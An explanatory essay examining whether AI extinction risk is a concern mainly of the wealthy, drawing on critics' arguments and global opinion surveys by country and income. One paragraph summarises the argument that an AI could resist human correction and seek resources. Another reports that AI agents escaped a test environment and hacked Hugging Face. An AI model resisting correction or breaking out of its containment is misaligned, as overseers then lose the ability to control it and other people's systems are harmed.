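# Is AI risk mainly a concern for wealthy societies, or also for workers under economic pressure?

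## What does it mean to call AI risk a luxury concern?

Some researchers and company heads warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or escape human control. A common reply, the luxury concern objection, is that this danger matters mainly to people free of immediate economic pressure. A warehouse worker two months behind on rent might say that anyone who worries about machines ending the world must already have next month's rent covered, and that many of those people own shares in AI companies. The worker might add that the boss is using scheduling software to cut workers' hours while politicians hold hearings about something out of a film. If more AI meant more jobs in town, the worker might even think the gamble worth taking, but would still want what is hurting people now to be dealt with first.

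Other workers in the same position would disagree, and many people who make the objection in print are professors and journalists. The objection contains several claims, and a person could accept some and reject the rest.

### The terms

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dystopia from which people could never recover. Most people have extinction in mind when they argue about AI, and in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using the term mainly for extinction.

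Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It may or may not end in extinction. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large panel of experts, lists it as a hypothesised risk. According to a summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

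Present harms are the damage AI is already doing, such as lost work, unfair automated decisions, surveillance and underpaid data labelling (tagging and checking the examples AI systems learn from). Economic precarity means having income or work so insecure that a small shock threatens basic needs. The Pulitzer Center published an account of a South African data worker, identified as Tasneem, who starts her day by logging on to a chat server and hoping there will be something to do. For one project, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show interest, and those who were too slow got nothing.

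Swoboda and colleagues set out, step by step, the argument that AI could be dangerous on the scale of extinction. Engineers find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system that can improve its own design might soon surpass human ability. If people then noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, the system would have a reason to resist, and might succeed because it could plan and persuade better than they could. Someone could also use AI to make a lethal pathogen, even if the system did what its user wanted. Critics dispute most of these steps.

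### How the objection developed

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of this argument in June 2016. In the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings from Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", meaning mainly discrimination built into software. In lines that Boing Boing reprinted, she observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) were "affluent white men". A machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat to them, she wrote, but for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". The title refers to race and sex, but Crawford also had wealth in mind. In a Twitter post shared by pennmkse, a University of Pennsylvania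 account, she said the piece was about "why billionaires fear the rise of an AI apex predator". That October, she and Ryan Calo took the complaint to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), which argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

The dispute reached a much wider public in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", and four of that paper's authors objected within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, wrote that the signatories had ignored worker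 exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power and focused on "imaginary" digital minds. They wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including "gig workers struggling to pay their bills". Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, came closest to the word "luxury" when she told Reuters, for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that "some of us" lack. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

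Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the statement that most later critics criticised. Its single sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed at launch, according to Goudarzi (2023). They included the chief executives of the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The organisers also acknowledged other problems. Their preamble, which DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentioned a broad range of "important and urgent risks", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included a call to address the harm people were already experiencing.

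Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, an AI educator and a computer scientist, replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* the same day. They granted that recent advances had perhaps made a runaway system more likely. But they argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once. If most signatories instead thought the danger was some way off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, as the three suspected, then risks that people could reduce today should come first. They added that a regulator built to guard against rogue machines might entrench the companies whose heads had signed.

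The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender conceded much less. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (printed in February 2024 as *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*), calls the potential for extinction "imagined" and all-powerful machines a "fantasy". They argue that language models produce fluent text without understanding. The harms they count as real include wrongful arrests, wage theft through management software, traumatic labelling work for low pay, and employers laying off staff, then rehiring them at lower pay to correct a machine's output.

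The critics roughly agreed on what to do next but disagreed about why. Gebru's group and Hanna and Bender treated the extinction scenario as unreal, while Lazar and colleagues treated it as possible but less urgent. If the scenario is a fantasy, even a society with money to spare has no reason to spend any on it. The case for spending money on a real but distant risk depends on how distant it is, and news from AI labs could change that estimate.

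In September 2026 there was a good deal of such news. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there on safety, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. The American socialist magazine Jacobin then published both of the 2023 positions and a reply to them inside nine days:

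- Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), took the "unreal" side. A language model, he argued, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, so the step from a misdirected goal to a takeover never gets started.
- Leigh Phillips answered from the left in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Past false alarms are a reason to demand evidence, in Phillips's view, and no proof that the wolf does not exist.
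- Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), did not deny the future danger but thought people were forgetting the present one. His lead example was a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which sent American forces to intercept the vessel before officials caught the error.

In a newer academic version of this criticism, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that whoever defines "safety" decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. If their argument is right, "existential" and "present" are not neutral labels for two sets of problems.

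### Six claims in one objection

The warehouse worker's complaint contains all six of the following, and most published versions contain at least two.

- The opinion claim is that wealthy people and countries worry about AI risk and poorer ones do not. "Fear is a privilege," the anthropologist Payal Arora said in an interview with Abdelsattar (2025), in *'Fear is a privilege'*, contrasting Western gloom with the energy of young people in China, India and Kenya. She was talking about fear of AI in general, job losses included, and not about extinction in particular.
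- According to the trade-off claim, poorer people have reason to accept more risk in return for growth. Arora comes near this as well. Writing for Imminent, the research arm of a translation company, she describes people who face poverty and joblessness as "rational optimists" who see in AI a new tool for old problems. The bargain she has in mind there is over everyday uses of AI, so the claim about catastrophic risk goes a good way further than she does.
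- The harm claim is about who gets hurt by what. It says that the AI harms that fall on workers and poorer countries are the present ones, not the catastrophic ones. Hanna and Bender's list is a clear case, and Conor Lynch's In These Times article *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, from December 2026, carries the line that the industry is "already a disaster for workers". An essay from the AI Now Institute complicates the picture. Its argument is that a society's exposure and vulnerability help determine what is existential for it, so that inequality between North and South could produce existential risks with no superintelligence involved.
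- People who make the crowding-out claim say that attention to extinction takes attention, money or law-making from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, gave the reasoning in 2023: governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders have limits too. The phrase for the result in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is "deferred justice".
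- The credibility claim is that a worry raised by privileged people deserves less belief. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the commercial version, in which a warning of extinction doubles as an advertisement for the product's power. This need not be an accusation of lying. Seymour, who also calls the warnings a sales pitch, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.
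- Last is the priority claim, that present harms to badly off people should morally come first. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, accept that the trillions who may live in the future count, but they want ethics to start by ensuring that "people living now can lead minimally good lives".

None of the six implies that the danger is unreal. In economics, a luxury good, such as a yacht, is one on which people spend a larger share of their income as they grow richer. The term describes only how spending changes with income. Someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction has a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's finances.

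The claims are also independent of one another. Rich people could fear AI most even if poor people would suffer most from a catastrophe, in which case the opinion claim would be true and the harm claim false. Similarly, in a river town, comfortable families on the hill might attend every meeting about flood defences while families on the low ground, who would lose more in a flood, stay away because they are working late shifts. Or poor people might be more frightened of AI, and it could still be right to deal with wages first. A warning about AI can also be correct even if an executive profits from it.

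Three of the claims are factual. Researchers can use surveys to assess the opinion claim, and experiments, budgets and legislative records to assess the crowding-out claim. The harm claim requires labour-market evidence and some account of whom a catastrophe would hit. The priority claim is moral, and no survey could establish it. The other two are harder to classify. Whether growth is worth a given risk depends partly on the size of each, which is a factual question, and partly on what people may reasonably choose for themselves and for others who never agreed. The credibility claim is about evidence, specifically whether wealth or a stake in an AI company makes a person's warnings less reliable, and by how much.

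Accepting or rejecting one of these claims therefore doesn't settle the others, though some must be combined to support a practical conclusion. The view that present suffering comes first conflicts in practice with warnings about extinction only if the two causes compete for something, such as money or a legislature's time. Even if they do compete, it takes a further argument to establish which should give way.

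## Are richer people and richer countries more worried about AI?

The claim that the rich worry about AI and the poor do not is about half right for countries. In 2025 and 2026, people in rich countries were generally more pessimistic about AI than people in poorer ones, though many people in poorer countries worried too. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the pattern was roughly the reverse. Evidence on rich and poor people within the same country is patchier, and much of it suggests that poorer people are warier.

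Nearly all of this evidence is about AI in general or about jobs. Someone can expect AI to eliminate call-centre work without ever having considered whether it could cause human extinction, so answers to questions about jobs are very weak evidence of how much people fear extinction.

### The 2021 World Risk Poll

Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). Interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and decide for themselves, then asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's own country over the next two decades. Worldwide, 39 percent chose help, 28 percent chose harm, and 30 percent had no opinion or did not know.

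People in poorer countries were more wary of AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35 percent of people in low-income countries and 34 percent in lower-middle-income countries expected AI to do mostly harm. The share was 51 percent in Eastern Africa, with clear majorities in Tanzania, Uganda and Kenya. In Kenya it was 57 percent in 2021, although Payal Arora later presented young Kenyans as a contrast to Western pessimism.

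Eastern Asia was at the other end, with only 13 percent expecting mostly harm. Nine of the ten countries with the widest margin of hope over fear were rich (South Korea, Japan, Germany, Estonia and the five Nordic states), and the tenth was China. The foundation's explanation was that people in countries that lead in a technology expect a share of the growth, while late adopters are only customers and may notice the disruption more than the benefits. The United States does not fit this explanation very well. It led the world in AI, yet 34 percent of Americans expected mostly harm and 32 percent mostly help, which made them about as wary as people in the poorest countries.

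China also accounts for more than half of the seven-point gap between low-income countries, where 35 percent expected mostly harm, and the world as a whole, where 28 percent did. Its population is very large and very optimistic. Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the foundation excluded all three from its comparison of people who had and had not experienced discrimination. In the remaining countries, 35 percent of those who had experienced it expected mostly harm, as did 32 percent of those who had not. The average without China must therefore be between 32 and 35 percent, at most three points below the figure for low-income countries.

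The 2021 results show that people in poor countries clearly did worry about AI, which is evidence against the claim that it mainly concerns wealthy societies. The results are weaker evidence that poor countries worry more, because whether their people worried much more than everyone else depends on which part of the world they are compared with.

### Surveys since ChatGPT

By 2025, people in richer countries had begun to worry more about AI than people in poorer ones. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* plots national income against survey answers that Ipsos collected for Stanford University's yearly AI Index. In every surveyed country with an income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people on balance expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were rich, including the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway. Norway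 had been among the ten most hopeful countries in 2021.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries that year whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally concerned and excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Concern outweighed excitement everywhere except South Korea and Israel, according to the Economics Observatory. This counts against the second half of the opinion claim, because more people were concerned than excited in India and Nigeria, even though these were among the less concerned countries surveyed.

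The results from 2026 are similar:

- Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. As GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports, the United States and Canada had the largest surplus of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the largest surplus of optimists, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.
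- Pew expanded its survey to 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, written with three colleagues, devotes a chapter to concerns about AI being especially widespread in high-income countries. Across the 37, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent, and 41 percent felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). (The median is the figure for the middle country when all of them stand in order.)
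- Gallup, working with Microsoft, asked people in 37 countries about their feelings towards AI. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them, as Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported. The other three were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Across Pew's survey as a whole, more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that this view was more common in high-income than in middle-income countries. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, roughly seven in ten adults or more expected AI to reduce jobs over the next two decades. People in richer countries were also more worried that AI would widen economic inequality.

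Income is only a rough guide to worry about AI. Singapore, for example, is rich but strongly optimistic. Ipsos found Southeast Asia the most hopeful region, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with the more sceptical publics of North America and Europe. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell, who wrote up the results in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), thinks the dividing line may be cultural. He told 404 Media that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all came near the top for worry, which he called "a uniquely Western phenomenon" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026). Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many of these countries also have a lot of daily users.

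Egypt and Palestine complicate that description. Diego-Rosell tentatively suggested that people already under a lot of stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI, though he added that Gallup's data can't separate the two. If he is right, hardship can raise worry about AI as well as crowd it out.

### Why the 2021 and 2026 results differ

Part of the difference comes from the questions each survey asks. In 2025 Brazil was one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey, with about half of adults more concerned than excited. A year later it was the fourth most optimistic of the 15 countries Public First surveyed. Brazilians may have changed their minds, but the same person could easily have given both answers, thinking AI will do society good on the whole while feeling uneasy about having it in daily life.

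The gap between general feelings about AI and expectations about jobs is even wider in South Korea. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, but in 2026 around seven in ten expected it to destroy jobs. South Koreans can therefore appear either relaxed about AI or frightened of it, depending on the poll.

Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Interviewers for the World Risk Poll offered two options, help or harm, and only 2 percent of people worldwide insisted on neither. Pew also offers a middle option, which 37 percent of Americans chose in its recent survey, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Pew's 52 percent is therefore not comparable with the World Risk Poll's 34 percent.

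In Roser's comparison of five American surveys, the size of the majority varied, but negative views outnumbered positive ones every time. Americans had been almost evenly split in 2021. Since no recent wording produced an even split, much of the change in American opinion is probably real rather than an effect of question wording.

Opinion barely changed between 2019 and 2021. In countries that took part in both rounds of the World Risk Poll, the share expecting AI to mostly help went from 40 to 39 percent, and the share expecting it to mostly harm went from 30 to 28 percent. But opinion had time to change after that, and ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. A Norwegian asked about thinking machines in 2021 probably had in mind a voice assistant or a robot from a film, but by 2026 might well have been thinking of the software on their office computer.

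The surveys also cover different countries. Pew's 2026 report covers only high- and middle-income countries, and Public First's seven emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam) are all middle-income. When a headline from either survey contrasts rich countries with poor ones, the poor ones are actually middle-income, and the world's poorest countries are not included. Gallup plans to extend its survey to 140 countries, which should help fill this gap.

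I doubt that missing countries explain the whole reversal.

In 2021, people in lower-middle-income countries were about as wary as people in low-income ones (34 percent compared with 35 percent). The recent surveys do cover lower-middle-income countries, such as India and Nigeria.

### Hearing about AI and using it

Pew Research Center (2025) found a strong correlation between income and awareness of AI, with people in richer countries having heard more about it. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, 47 percent a little and 14 percent nothing. According to Tangermann's report on the survey for the news site Futurism, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya.

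The gap was probably even wider in 2021. Only 22 percent of people in low-income economies had used the internet in the month before their World Risk Poll interview. Many of the East Africans who expected harm from AI were judging it from a one-sentence description.

Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, links the findings on jobs to awareness of AI. People who have heard more about AI are more likely to believe that it will eliminate jobs, and such people are more common in rich countries. But people who use AI tend to view it more positively. Gallup found that frequent users trusted AI more and worried about it less. In the World Risk Poll, 44 percent of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help, compared with 28 percent of those without.

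These findings are compatible, because hearing about a technology and using it are different experiences. An accountant in Toronto might use a chatbot every day, quite like it, and still read every week that it will soon do the whole job. The direction of cause and effect is also unknown. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup cannot tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or people who are already comfortable use it more.

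If differences in awareness explain most of the gap between countries, the gap should narrow as news about AI spreads. If people need financial security before they can worry about AI, the gap should last as long as the difference in incomes does. Surveys that repeat the same question over time could distinguish between these explanations.

### Counting people who have no opinion

Low awareness also distorts the percentages, because people who have no opinion lower the figures for both hope and fear. In 2021, 70 percent of respondents in South Korea expected AI mostly to help and 15 percent expected it mostly to harm, compared with 56 and 13 percent in China. The richer country seems more hopeful by 14 points, but 28 percent of Chinese respondents had no opinion or did not know, twice the South Korean share.

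Among people who chose either help or harm, South Koreans and Chinese were about equally hopeful. In South Korea, 85 percent chose a side and 70 percent chose help, so 82 percent of those who chose a side were hopeful. In China, 69 percent chose a side and 56 percent chose help, which makes 81 percent. Almost all of the difference in hope between the two countries came from people who had not made up their minds.

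The table below shows the same calculation for several regions in the World Risk Poll. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| Place, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Chose neither side | Harm, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| China | 56 | 13 | 31 | 19 |
| Southern Europe | 44 | 35 | 21 | 44 |
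| Northern America | 33 | 34 | 33 | 51 |
| Northern Africa | 23 | 33 | 44 | 59 |
| Eastern Africa | 22 | 51 | 27 | 70 |

Nearly the same share of people answered "mostly harm" in Northern Africa (33 percent) and Northern America (34 percent). Among people who chose a side, the share was higher in Northern Africa, at 59 percent compared with 51 percent. Southern Europe had a higher share than either region when everyone was counted, but a lower share than both among people who chose a side. Leaving out the undecided therefore makes the worry in Africa stand out more.

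Neither way of counting is the correct one. People without an opinion, who were more than two-fifths of the population in Northern Africa, might not divide like everyone else once they form one. But quoting only the raw figure treats them as unworried without good reason.

A similar problem affects some of Gallup's 2026 results. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. In the median country, 81 percent of adults were aware of AI. If 55 percent of the aware adults in such a country were hopeful, they would be only about 45 percent of all its adults (0.81 × 55). The difference would be larger in a country where fewer people had heard of AI.

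### Why might people in richer countries worry more?

The Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, which found that workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The researchers suggested three explanations, all hard to test. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills, while people in richer countries think first of losing their jobs. Workers in richer countries also have more experience of information technology and may know more about its dangers. Finally, generative AI can do the kind of service work that is more common in rich economies, whereas earlier automation mostly threatened factory jobs.

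None of these explanations requires people in rich countries to be free of money troubles. Two of the three are about the fear of losing work, which is itself an economic pressure. A translator in Rotterdam who worries about AI because clients have stopped calling isn't indulging in a luxury, even though the Netherlands is rich. If such people account for much of the worry in rich countries, the survey results support the opinion claim as a description while undermining the usual reason for making it, which is that only comfortable people have time for this sort of fear. (Whether AI is in fact taking their work is a separate matter, and surveys of expectations cannot settle it.)

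The first explanation is also close to the trade-off claim, since people who expect AI to bring growth may accept some danger to get it. But people can hope for growth without being willing to risk a catastrophe, and the study's questions covered only the economy.

### Richer and poorer people in the same country

National averages cannot show which people within a country are worried about AI. Imaginary figures for two countries, each with a well-paid half and a badly paid half, show why. In the rich country, 50 percent of the well-paid and 60 percent of the badly paid worry about AI, so the national figure is 55 percent. In the poor country, the shares are 25 and 35 percent, so the national figure is 30 percent. Worry is much more common in the rich country, yet within both countries it is more common among the badly paid. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake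 of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages.

Lloyd's Register Foundation reported that even in high-income countries with widespread internet access, people with low incomes and people who had experienced discrimination were warier of risks such as misuse of their personal information and bias in automated assessments. In Norway, Denmark and Sweden, three of the most hopeful countries in the world at the time, between 21 and 26 percent of people who had experienced discrimination over race, skin colour or sex expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with between 11 and 15 percent of other people. Discrimination is not the same as poverty, but people who experience it are the kind of people contrasted with the privileged in the objection that AI risk is a luxury concern.

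The foundation's clearest figures by personal finances are about data theft. Among internet users worldwide, 35 percent of those living comfortably on their income were very worried that someone would steal their personal information, compared with 56 percent of those finding it very difficult to get by. The share varied greatly by country. In Malaysia, 82 percent of people in financial difficulty had this worry, while in Lithuania 5 percent of those finding it very difficult to get by did. Data theft is a more familiar and much smaller danger than a machine takeover, so these figures don't show who fears a takeover. But they make it hard to argue that people short of money have no attention left for technological risks.

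The pattern is similar for internet access. In the World Risk Poll, 32 percent of people without it expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with 26 percent of people with it. People without access were also more likely to have no view. Among those who chose a side, 53 percent of people without access expected harm, compared with 37 percent of people with it. Education doesn't fully explain the gap, since even among people with primary schooling or less, those who were online were more hopeful. But these figures combine respondents worldwide, so some of the gap reflects differences between countries rather than between people in the same country.

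Better-off people may have had more good experiences with AI. Ipsos (2026) asked workers in 32 countries whether AI had saved them time at work in the previous year. Among those with higher incomes, 70 percent said it had, compared with 60 percent in middle-income households and 54 percent in low-income ones. This gives well-paid workers a reason to view AI favorably, whatever they believe about its long-term dangers.

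In its 25-country report, Pew Research Center (2025) used different education cut-offs depending on national income. People who had finished upper secondary school but gone no further counted as more educated in middle-income countries and less educated in high-income ones. This makes sense for ranking people within their own societies, but it can put a Kenyan and a German with the same schooling in opposite groups. Comparing "more educated" and "less educated" people worldwide is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of schooling itself.

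Age also complicates the comparison, because it affects both income and worry. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 63 percent of Americans aged 65 and over expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 72 to 74 percent in every younger group. Many retired people have low incomes and no job to lose, so including them may make a low-income bracket look less worried about job loss than its workers are.

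Expectations of job losses have risen most among the youngest adults. The share of Americans under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in June 2026. But in every country where Pew asked about AI in general in 2025, adults over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, the shares were 59 percent and 18 percent. Older people seem more uneasy about AI in daily life, while younger people have more reason to think about its effect on their careers. A poll about one of these worries would be a poor guide to the other, and the same may be true when comparing rich and poor people.

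### Who worries about extinction?

There is too little evidence on fear of extinction from AI by income to establish whether rich or poor people are more afraid. Most international polling covers feelings about AI, jobs or harm in general. In the World Risk Poll, someone who thought AI would kill everyone and someone who expected to lose their job could both have answered that AI would mostly do harm, so breaking those answers down by income would not show which of them feared extinction.

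Public First's survey comes closer. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and GZERO Media reports that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Seven of the 15 countries were emerging economies, but GZERO gives this result for all the countries together, so the fear could be much rarer in Nigeria than in Canada. Losing control of AI also would not necessarily lead to extinction.

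Some older, indirect evidence comes from the World Risk Poll, which asked people whether they would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 65 percent said they would not, and no more than 45 percent in any country said they would. Unease about machines that act on their own was therefore common in both rich and poor countries, though this is very different from believing that AI could end humanity.

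Exposure to the warnings probably matters too. Gault points out that Americans had spent months hearing from company insiders that AI could end all life on Earth. People who have never come across that argument can hardly worry about it, and they are more likely to live in countries where few people have heard much about AI. A gap in fear of extinction between Canada and Kenya might then reflect what people had heard and have little to do with their finances. To find out, a pollster would have to ask about extinction directly, report how many people had no opinion, and compare people of different incomes who were the same age and had heard similar amounts about AI.

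## Why do people who think extinction possible rank it below other problems?

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent of all voters polled thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high.

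Expecting extinction also made little difference to how voters ranked AI. If 27 percent expected extinction and 25 percent expected it without ranking AI highly, about 2 percent expected it and ranked AI highly. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with 5 to 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could shift either share by a few points. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think it was likely to wipe out humanity, and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

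### What a ranking measures

The "don't care" in the headline is stronger than the numbers support. Issue salience is how high people rank a problem among those they want dealt with, not whether they think it is real. A tenant may be sure that the building's old wiring will start a fire one day and still write to the landlord about the broken boiler first, because it is winter and they need heat.

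Where AI ranks depends heavily on how the question is asked. When pollsters ask about each issue separately, a voter can call all of them very important. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 84 percent of registered voters rated the economy very important. When voters can choose only two issues, they have to leave others out. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, 4 percent picked AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. AI was at 4 percent again a month later, in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

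AI ranks even lower when people have to name an issue without a list to choose from. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than half a percent mentioned computers or technology. The same month, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. The economy came first with 29 percent, and AI did not reach the 4 percent needed to appear among the main answers.

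Yet many Americans who leave AI off such lists want the government to act on it. In a summer survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, gave likely voters a choice between mandatory standards for the most advanced systems and no regulation. Seventy-eight percent chose standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. These majorities may be soft, because agreeing with a proposal in a survey commits respondents to nothing, but they suggest that most people are not indifferent.

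People also rank other possible causes of extinction low. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war and 16 percent chose robots or AI. But in Gallup's July poll, only 2 percent named war in general or fear of war as the most important problem, and another 3 percent named war in the Middle East. People who picked nuclear war may not expect it soon, or at all, but the comparison suggests that many of the reasons people rank AI extinction low apply to remote catastrophes in general.

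The priority people give an issue can also change quickly while their opinion of it stays the same. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on what Americans want their government to work on, gives the example of abortion, which 2 percent named as a priority in 2020. After the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the share was 16 percent at the end of 2024, then fell to 4 percent a year later. Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, also used this example, saying that ending the right had always been unpopular but that polls gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. On this view, the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that.

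Only a smaller disaster or a near miss could change how people rank the risk of extinction, since extinction itself would leave nobody to reconsider. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment, disclosed in September 2026, might have been such an event. Two months later, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters still called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. More of the remaining voters may have chosen AI than before, but it had not displaced either issue.

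### Does hardship narrow attention?

One explanation is that people who are short of money concentrate on the shortage and neglect everything else. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir tested the general idea in *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012) by making people artificially rich or poor in a game. In one version, players guessed the most popular answers to survey questions. "Rich" players had 50 seconds a round and "poor" players had 15. When players could borrow time from later rounds at high interest, the poor ones borrowed heavily and scored lower than poor players who couldn't borrow. In another experiment, a preview of the next round's question helped rich players but not poor ones, who were apparently too absorbed in the current round to use it.

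That last result is the closest to the case of AI, since it concerns a future problem that people could plainly see. But answering quiz questions is very different from ranking national issues, and scarcity research has a mixed record on replication. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) reran 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples, and 13 replicated. An experiment by Shah and colleagues, in which poor players were more mentally tired than rich ones after a word game, did not. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then repeated all five of their original experiments in *An Exercise in Self-Replication* (2019). They again found that scarcity led to too much borrowing, but not that it caused mental fatigue.

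Studies of real poverty also disagree. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) gave reasoning tests to 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India before the harvest, when money was tight, and again afterwards. The farmers did better once they had been paid. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) compared low-income Americans just before and after payday and found no such difference in their thinking, though people waiting to be paid were more impatient about money.

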